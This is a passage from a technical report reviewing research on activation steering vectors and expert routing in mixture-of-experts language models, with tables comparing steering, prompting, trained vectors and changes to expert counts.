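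h ← h + αv

The simplest steering vector is the difference between two average activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of steering methods, used 72 texts that expressed a concept and 72 that did not.

A sparse autoencoder supplies vectors without labelled examples, because every feature in its dictionary has a direction, though someone still has to work out what the feature represents. Researchers often fix the feature's strength at α instead of adding a fixed amount. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replace the feature's current strength z with α, rebuild the activation, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. With d as the feature's direction, this simplifies to

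new h = h + (α − z)d

so the activation changes less at tokens where the feature is already strong.

Researchers can also train a vector v. They freeze the model's weights and adjust the numbers in v until the output improves, for example by matching sample answers or earning a reward for correct ones.

The source of the activations also matters, and those taken just before a behaviour seem to steer better than those from text that already displays it. For example, to make a model use many emoji, one could take the activation at the end of a prompt that asks for emoji, just before the answer begins, or average the activations over answers full of emoji. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared such choices in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Vectors from the last token of the prompt produced the intended behaviour in readable text 48% of the time,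 compared with 20% for vectors averaged over finished answers.

### Why strength matters

Anthropic gave the best-known demonstration of steering in May 2024. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a sparse autoencoder with about 34 million features, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded most strongly to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. For 24 hours, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with this feature turned up. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that when a user asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

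The demonstration showed that the direction affects the output, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique of the research, points out that the researchers pinned the feature at ten times its natural activation. When the feature was active in a text at all, Anthropic's automated ratings typically classed the text as irrelevant to the bridge. A direction's effect at high strength may therefore differ from its role in ordinary text.

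Weak steering may have no visible effect because it adds too little support to change which tokens score highest. Strong steering damages the rest of the activation, partly through interference. In the earlier illustration, with 8,192 dimensions and a million features in random directions, adding one feature at a strength of 10 shifts the other readings by about 0.11, which is too little to matter. At a strength of 50, the typical shift is 0.55, and about 18% of the inactive features read as on.

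The model also rescales the activation before each layer, which adds to the damage. Suppose the activation has a length of 100 and the steering vector is at right angles to it. If the steering vector has a length of 50, the original content keeps 89% of its strength after rescaling. If the length is 500, the original content keeps only 20%, and later layers receive much the same input whatever the user asked.

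Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured how steering strength (α) affected 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. As they increased α from 1 to 20, the intended behaviour generally became stronger and then weaker, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. The distance between the two averages used to make a vector did not predict how well it would steer. Vectors made from more examples steered better and could be used at higher strengths.

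Moderate steering can have almost no side effects. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that steering at strengths from −5 to 5, on its own scale, had no significant effect on the abilities tested. Steering with one neutrality feature reduced social bias on nine dimensions without necessarily harming those abilities. The usable range differs between features, so researchers usually try many strengths and keep the best.

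### Whether answers stay correct

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested how steering affects accuracy. They used Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a description such as "be funny", finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish funny from unfunny examples, and chooses a strength for each feature. They steered two Llama models towards 14 behaviours while the models answered 171 MMLU questions, three from each of its 57 subjects. Another language model rated behaviour and coherence out of 5.

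| Model and measure | No instruction | Prompt | Steering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: intended behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B: coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| 8B: correct answers | 64% | 66% | 46% | 53% |
| 70B: intended behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B: coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B: correct answers | 86% | 87% | 73% | 79% |

Steering changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points in the smaller model and 13 in the larger one. The loss varied by behaviour. Steering the 8B model to be concise or diplomatic left accuracy at about 61%, while steering it to be educational and accessible reduced accuracy to 25%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions. Prompts that asked for the same 14 behaviours did not lower average accuracy, so the loss came from steering, not from the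 behaviours.

Sprejer and colleagues counted a response as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, which happened mostly in incoherent text. The lower scores may therefore partly reflect failures to finish or format an answer, rather than lost knowledge. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering Phi-3 Mini towards refusal also lowered its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning, although the model did not refuse any of the test questions.

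These experiments measured the side effects of directions chosen for other purposes. None of the 14 behaviours was "answer correctly", so the results provide little evidence about whether a better-chosen direction could raise accuracy.

Bas and Novak's results suggest that the type of behaviour matters. They compared steering against a prompt that told the model who or what to be, and had another language model score the answers out of 100 for how well they fitted.

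| Target | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak think steering works for general dispositions but cannot supply the specific knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. But the model had enough of this knowledge to imitate public figures, since a prompt raised its score to 89. A single vector made from a small set of example prompts apparently did not get the model to use this knowledge. Failing to steer a model towards something is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

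Even when steering matched prompting on the trait, its answers could be worse in other ways. Across all trials, relevance scores averaged 44 for steering and about 80 for prompting, and coherence scores averaged 49 for steering and about 88 for prompting.

### Steering compared with prompting

The *AxBench* comparison covered 500 concepts in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2, separately for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Wu and colleagues also used AUC to measure how well each method detected the concept in a text.

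| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a small trained addition to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
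| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected a concept greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

If the overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy" in the earlier example are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a probe can use the vector (1, −0.75) to measure "cat" without interference from "happy". But adding that vector to an activation adds 1.56 times the "cat" direction and subtracts 0.94 times the "happy" direction. A probe that is better at filtering out related features may therefore disturb them more when someone uses it to steer.

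Later work narrowed the gap with prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled features by comparing their activity with the tags users put on online forum posts, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several sets of topics, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features worked about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, but prompting was still better. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as "controlled damage", more useful for checking what a feature does than for running a product.

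*On representation steering* (Wu, 2025), a blog post by one of the researchers behind *AxBench*, also concludes that the newer methods still trail prompting, except at suppressing a concept. A trained method called RePS suppressed concepts reliably and resisted adversarial prompts that made the model ignore a written instruction.

The comparison somewhat favours prompting, because developers train these models to follow instructions. It also measures control over what a model writes about. If prompting makes a model mention baseball more reliably than steering does, we still don't know which method would bring out more of its mathematical ability.

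### Vectors trained for correct answers

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained steering vectors by reinforcement learning. They added one vector at the end of every layer, froze all the original weights, and rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. For comparison, they also trained all the weights in the usual way. These are the results for models trained and tested on MATH, a set of competition problems:

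| Model | Before training | All weights trained | Only vectors trained | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 44.5% | 51.4% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 70.4% | 65.3% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 27.4% | 22.1% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 52.4% | 50.8% | 92% |

On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the vectors recovered 88–100% of the gain. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so its vectors contain about 131,000 numbers in total, compared with the model's 8 billion weights.

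The very low starting scores exaggerate how much reasoning the vectors brought out. The reward required answers in a particular format. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 39% for the same untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 500 problems from MATH, with greedy decoding, a different prompt and a language model as the grader. Much of the rise from 1.5% to 51.4% could therefore come from better formatting and more reliable sampling.

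To study what such vectors do, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at only one layer at a time in a follow-up paper, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer recovered over half of the gain from full training, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Its main effect was to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "To", as in "To solve this problem". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without any steering, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the equivalent word was "Step" and the effect was weaker.

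Over a third of the gain from fully training the Qwen model came from one uninformative word, much as "Alright" helped in the study by Zhang and colleagues. So some of a trained vector's effect can be achieved without access to the activations.

Vectors at earlier layers affected more than the opening word. A single vector gave a sizeable improvement at most layers, and one at the second-to-last layer also promoted words such as "calculations" in place of "solution", which may discourage the model from ending its work too soon. No single vector matched the combined effect of vectors at every layer under ordinary sampling, but several did under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Part of the benefit of using every layer therefore seems to come from sharpening, which makes likely tokens even more likely.

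Image generators show a similar pattern. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), reinforcement learning on steering vectors alone improved an image model, SD3.5-M, more than full training did on tests of written text in images and on a human preference score. In a user study, however, people rated the two versions about equally.

### Applying the right vector at the right time

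A vector at a fixed layer acts on every token, whether or not it is needed there. Venhoff and colleagues tested what happens when steering depends on the current step of the reasoning. They worked with pairs of models, each consisting of a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, and a reasoning model made from it. Their method has three stages:

1. They average the reasoning model's activations over each sentence and train a very small sparse autoencoder on the results. It sorts sentences into 5 to 15 types of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal.
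2. They train one vector for each type in the base model. Training uses only positions where the two models predict different next tokens, and adjusts the vectors so that the base model moves towards the reasoning model's choice. They train these vectors separately because an autoencoder's directions describe variation in the activations and may not cause the behaviour.
3. They run the two models side by side. When the models disagree about the next token, the reasoning model's activation determines which type of step is due, and the program adds that type's vector to the base model. The base model still writes the text.

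Four of the reasoning models, from the Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) family, were trained from their base models with reinforcement learning alone. For these, steering the base model recovered an average of 76% of the difference between the base and reasoning models on three mathematics tests. The program steered only about 5–12% of tokens. The other five reasoning models were trained wholly or partly on worked examples of reasoning, and steering recovered only about 11% of their advantage. The table gives accuracy on the same 500 MATH problems and the share recovered on GSM8K.

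| Reasoning model | Base | Steered base | Reasoning model | Recovered on MATH | Recovered on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 83% |
| ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 71% |
| ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 88% |
| ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 94% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 32% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while learning from another model's worked reasoning also adds new ones. Yue and colleagues likewise found that distilled models beat their starting models no matter how many answers they sampled. The low recovery for distilled models could also mean the method failed to find the right vectors. In the two larger ORZ pairs, the method did not recover about half of the improvement on MATH, so better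 timing of existing skills does not yet explain everything that reinforcement learning adds.

Control experiments on the 1.5B and 32B ORZ pairs suggest that both the directions and the timing of steering matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the difference on MATH and GSM8K. Picking the type of step at random cut this to 20–28%. Random directions of the same length made both models perform worse than they did without steering. Steering at random positions recovered 28% in the larger pair and lowered accuracy in the smaller one.

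The steered base model also relies on the reasoning model, which reads every token and decides when to steer. Training on the reasoning model's token choices also set the steering strength. In a solution of 500 tokens, 60 choices among 15 vectors could encode about 230 bits, while a number from 0 to 999 needs only 10. Venhoff and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that so few interventions cannot contain enough information to produce the answers. Still, each type of step has one direction for all problems, so it is hard to see how the choices could specify a particular answer. More plausibly, the reasoning model supplies a plan, and the base model uses its own skills to carry it out.

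### Why concept vectors and trained vectors differ

A difference between averages includes everything that separates two sets of texts. For humour, this might be the jokes, an informal tone, shorter sentences and less attention to the question. This method does not select for correct answers, whereas reinforcement learning keeps a change only if it leads to more of them. Because it also adjusts the direction and strength together, reinforcement learning tends to avoid vectors that make the text incoherent.

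In *AxBench*, the vector that Wu and colleagues trained to detect and steer scored more than twice as high as the difference between averages, although both methods add one direction to the activation. These results suggest that adding a single vector is not the main limitation. Training does not guarantee a high score, since another trained vector in the same comparison scored only 0.03.

The studies also started with different kinds of models. Sprejer and colleagues steered models that already followed instructions and answered coherently, so an intervention could make them much worse. Most of the large gains from trained vectors came from base models, which often drift off topic or fail to present an answer properly. One exception is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already followed instructions but still gained 18 points on MATH from trained vectors.

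It is less clear how much a trained vector activates and how much it adds. Sinii and colleagues treat their results as evidence of latent ability on the working assumption that a vector can only amplify features already in the network. But if the next layer multiplies its input by W and adds an offset b, then, leaving out rescaling,

W(h + v) + b = Wh + (b + Wv)

Adding the vector has the same effect on that layer as changing its offsets, which are normally part of the weights. A vector can switch existing neurons on or off but cannot change the connections between them. Still, 131,000 trained numbers can store some new information, such as which methods tend to work on a type of problem, though not the answers to test problems that the training never included.

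The best evidence that the ability was already present comes from vectors whose effect has a simple substitute, such as the word "To". That word contains no information about how to solve a problem, so the accuracy it adds to Qwen2.5-Math-7B must come from the model's own weights. There is no such check for the rest of a trained vector's gain, which could combine skill the model already had with information the vector learned in training.

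## Activating several directions, or more experts, at once

Trained steering vectors raised accuracy most when researchers added one at every layer and trained them together. A more direct test of whether a model can use all its features at once is to activate extra parts that no one trained to work together and see whether its answers improve. Researchers have tried this with steering vectors made separately for different traits and with the experts in mixture-of-experts models.

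### Adding vectors made separately

The simplest way to steer towards several traits is to add all their vectors to the activation:

new h = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

How well this works depends partly on the angles between the vectors. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If v₁ and v₂ have length 1 and their cosine is c, their sum has a component of 1 + c along each.

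Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, measured these cosines for five conversational tones in the middle of Llama-3.2-3B. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, so adding both leaves each with 0.55 of its strength. "Casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46, so adding both raises each to 1.46 times its strength, which may be too strong for the model to handle. The vectors can also differ in length. Among the study's personality traits, some vectors were up to 2.8 times as long as others at the same layer, and the trait with the longest vector changed with depth. A plain sum therefore favours some traits over others.

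Vectors at right angles avoid this problem, but after rescaling, each added vector still weakens the others and the original content. In the earlier example, a steering vector half as long as the activation left the original content at 89% of its strength. Four such vectors, all at right angles to one another and to the activation, leave it at 71%. Keeping it at 89% would require making each of the four half as long.

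Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested combining steering vectors for writing styles such as a formal tone, rhyme or frequent similes. They first chose a layer and strength for each style separately. Steering towards one style at a time scored about 76 out of 100 on average in Qwen2.5-7B and 72 in Llama-3.1-8B, as rated by another language model. They then steered towards two styles at once, using several methods.

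| How they combined two vectors | Qwen: change in style score | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in style score | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the overlap, then add | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Use different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the vectors at their own strengths | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
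| Average at equal length, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the styles by at least 15 points, and the methods that kept the vectors at full strength produced the least coherent text. Subbiah and colleagues count coherence scores below 75 as somewhat incoherent. With four styles at once, most methods produced summaries and emails that showed no sign of the requested styles, or even showed their opposites.

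Part of this loss is dilution. Averaging four vectors gives each one a quarter of the total strength, and the researchers did not raise the total as they added more. Under the equal-length methods, coherence rose as vectors were added, which suggests the steering could have been stronger. But the methods without averaging lost almost as much style, and their steering could not have been made stronger in the same way.

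Adding more features for the *same* concept also seems to help little. In an attempt to recreate Golden Gate Claude with Llama-3.1-8B and the Eiffel Tower, steering two or eight Eiffel Tower features worked only marginally better than steering one. The features may have been near-copies of one another. The scores were also noisy, so the search could have missed a better set of steering strengths.

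### Separate layers and shared rotations

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*. They argue that earlier combinations failed because researchers had chosen the layers and strengths badly. Their language vectors worked best early in the network, and their conciseness vector worked best nearer the middle. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, they added a language vector at layer 6 and the conciseness vector at layer 14. They tested four models with 8 to 70 billion weights and scored each answer on language, reduction in length and relevance.

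Language and conciseness could take effect together, but not reliably. On average, the combination did worse than a prompt asking for both, and results varied widely across languages. In one published success, the model was asked how vaccines work and what herd immunity is. Its answer was in German and very short, but it contained grammatical errors and never mentioned herd immunity.

Subbiah and colleagues also put vectors at different layers, with poor results, but they chose only between layers 16 and 20, and their traits were all stylistic. A language and a preferred length may interfere with each other less than two stylistic traits do. Kang and colleagues found that the two kinds of vector were nearly at right angles, with some overlap in later layers, which they suggest explains the uneven results.

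Even a well-chosen layer may not stay the best one throughout an answer. In *SYNC*, Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026) tracked how closely each layer's activation matched the vectors for two traits while Llama-3.1-8B wrote an answer. The best-matching layers for the two traits were far apart and changed as the answer went on.

Ghasemi and colleagues replaced addition with rotation. Their method finds the small subspace that contains all the chosen traits' directions and leaves the rest of the activation alone. At each token, it computes for every trait k

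correction for trait k = max(0, −(activation · direction k))

so a trait that is already present gets no correction. It then turns the part of the activation inside the subspace towards the traits that need correcting, without changing its length. An optional step adds a small push afterwards. The table shows how much each method raised the average trait score in Llama-3.2-3B, on a scale from 0 to 10.

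| Traits steered at once | Tones: adding | Tones: rotating | Personality: adding | Personality: rotating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95 | 2.31 | 1.26 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 2.27 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 1.83 |

Rotation degrades less than adding vectors as the number of traits grows, so part of the failure of adding vectors comes from the method and not from the model. However, the two methods also differed in how many layers they were applied to. Because rotation keeps the activation's length, the researchers could apply it at every layer, while they added vectors at only a few. Rotation had no advantage with three tones in Qwen-2.5-7B.

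They also tested general ability on six short benchmarks, including math word problems and exam questions. On most of them, accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the unsteered model. The method preserved general ability better than the single-vector methods described earlier, but did not improve it. There is little reason to expect a casual, empathetic tone to help with arithmetic, and none of these studies combined directions chosen for correct answers.

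### How a router chooses experts

Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to activate more of a network, because most of the network is idle at any moment. Kimi K3 runs 16 of its 896 experts for each token, and one could try running 32, or all of them.

In each layer, a router multiplies the token's activation x by a matrix to get one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The router selects the k experts with the highest probabilities and rescales these so that they add up to 1. The layer's output is then a weighted sum:

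weight of expert i = pᵢ / (sum of p over the selected experts)

output = w₁E₁(x) + w₂E₂(x) + … + wₖEₖ(x)

Suppose the four most probable experts have probabilities of 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, and about two hundred others share the remaining 90%. With k = 4, the top four get weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The number k is normally the same in training and in use, but anyone who runs the model can change it with a single setting.

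### Running more experts than in training

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic MoE*, did this with four models. They trained each model further at its usual number of experts, then measured its average accuracy on nine benchmarks with half, the same or double that number. The last column shows accuracy with double the usual number after a modified form of training.

| Model (experts chosen per token in training) | Half | Same | Double | Double, modified training |
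|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B with 32 small added experts (2) | 45.5% | 47.9% | 48.1% | 49.0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B (8) | 35.3% | 41.4% | 41.1% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite (6) | 47.2% | 51.1% | 50.9% | 54.2% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B (6) | 69.6% | 71.6% | 71.0% | 72.9% |

Doubling the number of experts changed average accuracy by less than a percentage point in every model. In the LLaMA2 model, accuracy peaked at four experts and fell to 47.6% with six. Gu and colleagues describe this as a wall beyond which performance "degrades rapidly", but these figures support only the weaker claim that the extra experts contributed almost nothing. Scores on school mathematics problems rose slightly in all four models, but OLMoE and ERNIE got worse at programming.

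The researchers attribute this to the extra experts not having learned to work with the usual ones. Two active experts form one pair, while six form 15, and 14 of those include an expert that the router would normally have left out for that token. Gu and colleagues recorded how often each pair of experts was active together. Once accuracy had passed its peak, it fell further as this pattern moved away from the one in training. That correlation alone is weak evidence for the explanation, because anything that grows with the number of active experts would also correlate with the drop in accuracy.

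The modified training tests the explanation more directly. For each token, it draws the usual number of experts at random from a larger pool of high-ranking ones. With two experts drawn from a pool of eight, any pair has a 1 in 28 chance of selection, so over many tokens the experts learn to work in many combinations. Training takes no more compute than before, because the number of active experts is the same. A second change trains the router to rank the experts more clearly.

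After this training, accuracy rose as more experts ran. Doubling the usual number added 0.8 to 1.4 points. In the LLaMA2 model with six experts, leaving out the random draws lowered accuracy by 1.35 points, and leaving out the router change lowered it by 0.42, so training the experts in new combinations seems to matter more. The experts could evidently contribute more than they did, but the improvement required new weights, so under this report's definition it does not count as ability that the original model had left unused.

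Models also perform badly with far fewer experts than they were trained with. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) reports a large drop in performance when models trained with a fixed number of experts use only one, and much better results when the number varies during training. In its tests, cutting experts from early layers hurt performance more than cutting them from later layers.

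### Running half as many

Running a different number of experts than in training also changes how much weight each one gets. In *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Chen and Yao (2026) separated this effect from the effect of losing experts. In the example with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, running only the top two would normally rescale their weights to 0.57 and 0.43, giving both more influence than they had in training.

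Chen and Yao therefore use two numbers. The first, k₁, is how many experts the model runs. The second, k₂, affects only the rescaling, because the program divides by the sum of the k₂ highest probabilities. With k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 4, the two experts keep their original weights of 0.4 and 0.3. Raising k₂ to 16 makes these weights smaller, but the model still runs only two experts.

| Model | Experts run (k₁) | Rescaling (k₂) | MMLU | GSM8K |
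|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 8, as in training | 8 | 81.7% | 95.0% |
| | 4 | 4 | 77.0% | 88.4% |
| | 4 | 16 | 81.3% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10, as in training | 10 | 89.5% | 96.6% |
| | 5 | 5 | 87.4% | 92.4% |
| | 5 | 10 | 88.9% | 95.8% |

With suitable weights, both models lost less than a point when half of their usual experts were switched off. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) reports a related pattern in six other checkpoints with 1 to 30 billion parameters: the most damaging ways to switch off experts correspond to the rule used to weight them in training.

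Chen and Yao never ran more experts than in training, but their measurements suggest a second reason why running more helps little. In the smaller Qwen model, the top 8 experts receive 18.2% of the router's probability and the top 16 receive 26.2%. If 16 ran with ordinary rescaling, the usual eight would keep only about 69% of their weight, and the rest would go to lower-ranked experts. Gu and colleagues used ordinary rescaling, so some of the effect they attribute to untrained combinations could come from this dilution. A test with more experts and corrected weights would separate the effect of dilution from that of untrained combinations.

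The choice of experts mattered much more than their exact weights. Chen and Yao kept eight experts active and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Giving all eight equal weights raised perplexity by 50% on Wikipedia text. Drawing the eight at random in proportion to the router's probabilities raised it by 310%, and choosing them completely at random raised it by 1,667%.

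### Choosing different experts

If the choice matters this much, a better choice might improve answers without running anything extra. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail*, found that routers in several recent models strongly prefer a few experts and are nearly indifferent among the next few dozen. Running about half the usual number made little difference to greedy decoding but clearly lowered the chance of at least one success in many attempts. (The tests had only 120 and 198 questions, so they could easily have missed a loss of the size that Chen and Yao measured.)

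Expert-Sample keeps the top-ranked experts and draws the others at random from further down the ranking. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight experts, it always uses the top five and draws three from ranks 6 to 32. This disrupts the model much less than drawing all eight at random. Repeated attempts at a problem then use slightly different experts, in addition to the usual random choice of tokens.

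On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts (pass@32) rose from 85.4% to 91.9%. This increase is hard to interpret because each question has four options, so more varied guessing would also raise the score. Accuracy when a separate model picked one of the 32 answers is a more useful measure, and it rose from 59.1% to 62.6%, a difference of seven questions. Across four models and five benchmarks, accuracy measured this way rose by an average of 4.3 points.

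Chen and colleagues also looked at 13 AIME problems that Qwen had failed in all 32 ordinary attempts. With Expert-Sample, it solved four of them in 32 more attempts, compared with one using ordinary routing at a high temperature. Another 32 ordinary attempts might also have solved some, since a run of failures can be bad luck. But Expert-Sample neither changes the model's weights nor gives it information about the answer, so the consistent gains across benchmarks are good evidence of some unused ability. Expert-Sample can also put the model into internal states that sampling tokens from the same prompt would never produce.

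Random draws show that other routes can help, but they don't show where the router chooses badly. To find out, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, took reasoning that led to correct answers. At each token, they tried other sets of the same number of experts and compared how probable each set made the actual next token. The router usually chose well where the model was confident. At the uncertain tokens on which hard reasoning depends, it failed to select better sets available in the same network.

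Finding those sets this way requires knowing the correct next token, so it can't be done on a new problem. Trying many alternatives will also turn up some that look better by chance. Yoon and colleagues therefore retrained only the router in the final layer and left every expert unchanged. This shifted pass@k on difficult mathematics contests in two models, so at least some of the failures seem to come from the choice of experts rather than from the experts' abilities.

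Other methods adjust the routing for each question while the model is in use. *C3PO* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025) looks up similar questions that the model has answered successfully and changes the experts' weights to suit them. The paper reports accuracy gains of 7–15%, and estimates that ordinary routing leaves potential gains of 10–20% unrealised. The similar questions provide outside information about what tends to work, much as worked examples in a prompt do, but the method improved accuracy far more than such examples did. *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025) reports that, under a similar method, DeepSeek-V2-Lite shifted its computation towards experts suited to the task and its router became more confident.

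### Why more is not automatically better

Extra steering vectors and extra experts probably help less than expected for a similar reason. Training fitted each layer's weights to the activations that earlier layers normally produce. Adding four separately made steering vectors together, or using twelve experts instead of six, can produce activations outside the normal range, even if each part is useful alone. The random draws in Elastic MoE widen that range, and steering vectors trained together at every layer adapt to one another. Only the experiments on experts tested this explanation even somewhat directly.

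Running every expert at once would not activate every feature. Each expert contains many neurons, and its output depends on its input. If every expert ran on "The capital of Australia is", most neurons would stay inactive because nothing in the input would activate them. A single feature may also depend on several experts, or on attention layers that the router does not control.

The experts that a router leaves out are often irrelevant to the text. Chen and Yao compared the 64 most active experts in each layer on Wikipedia articles with the 64 most active on computer code. The two sets shared only 16% of their members, while two sets of 64 picked at random from the 256 experts would share about 25%. Switching on all 256 experts for a passage of prose would therefore add many that mostly handle other material and reduce the weight of the relevant ones.
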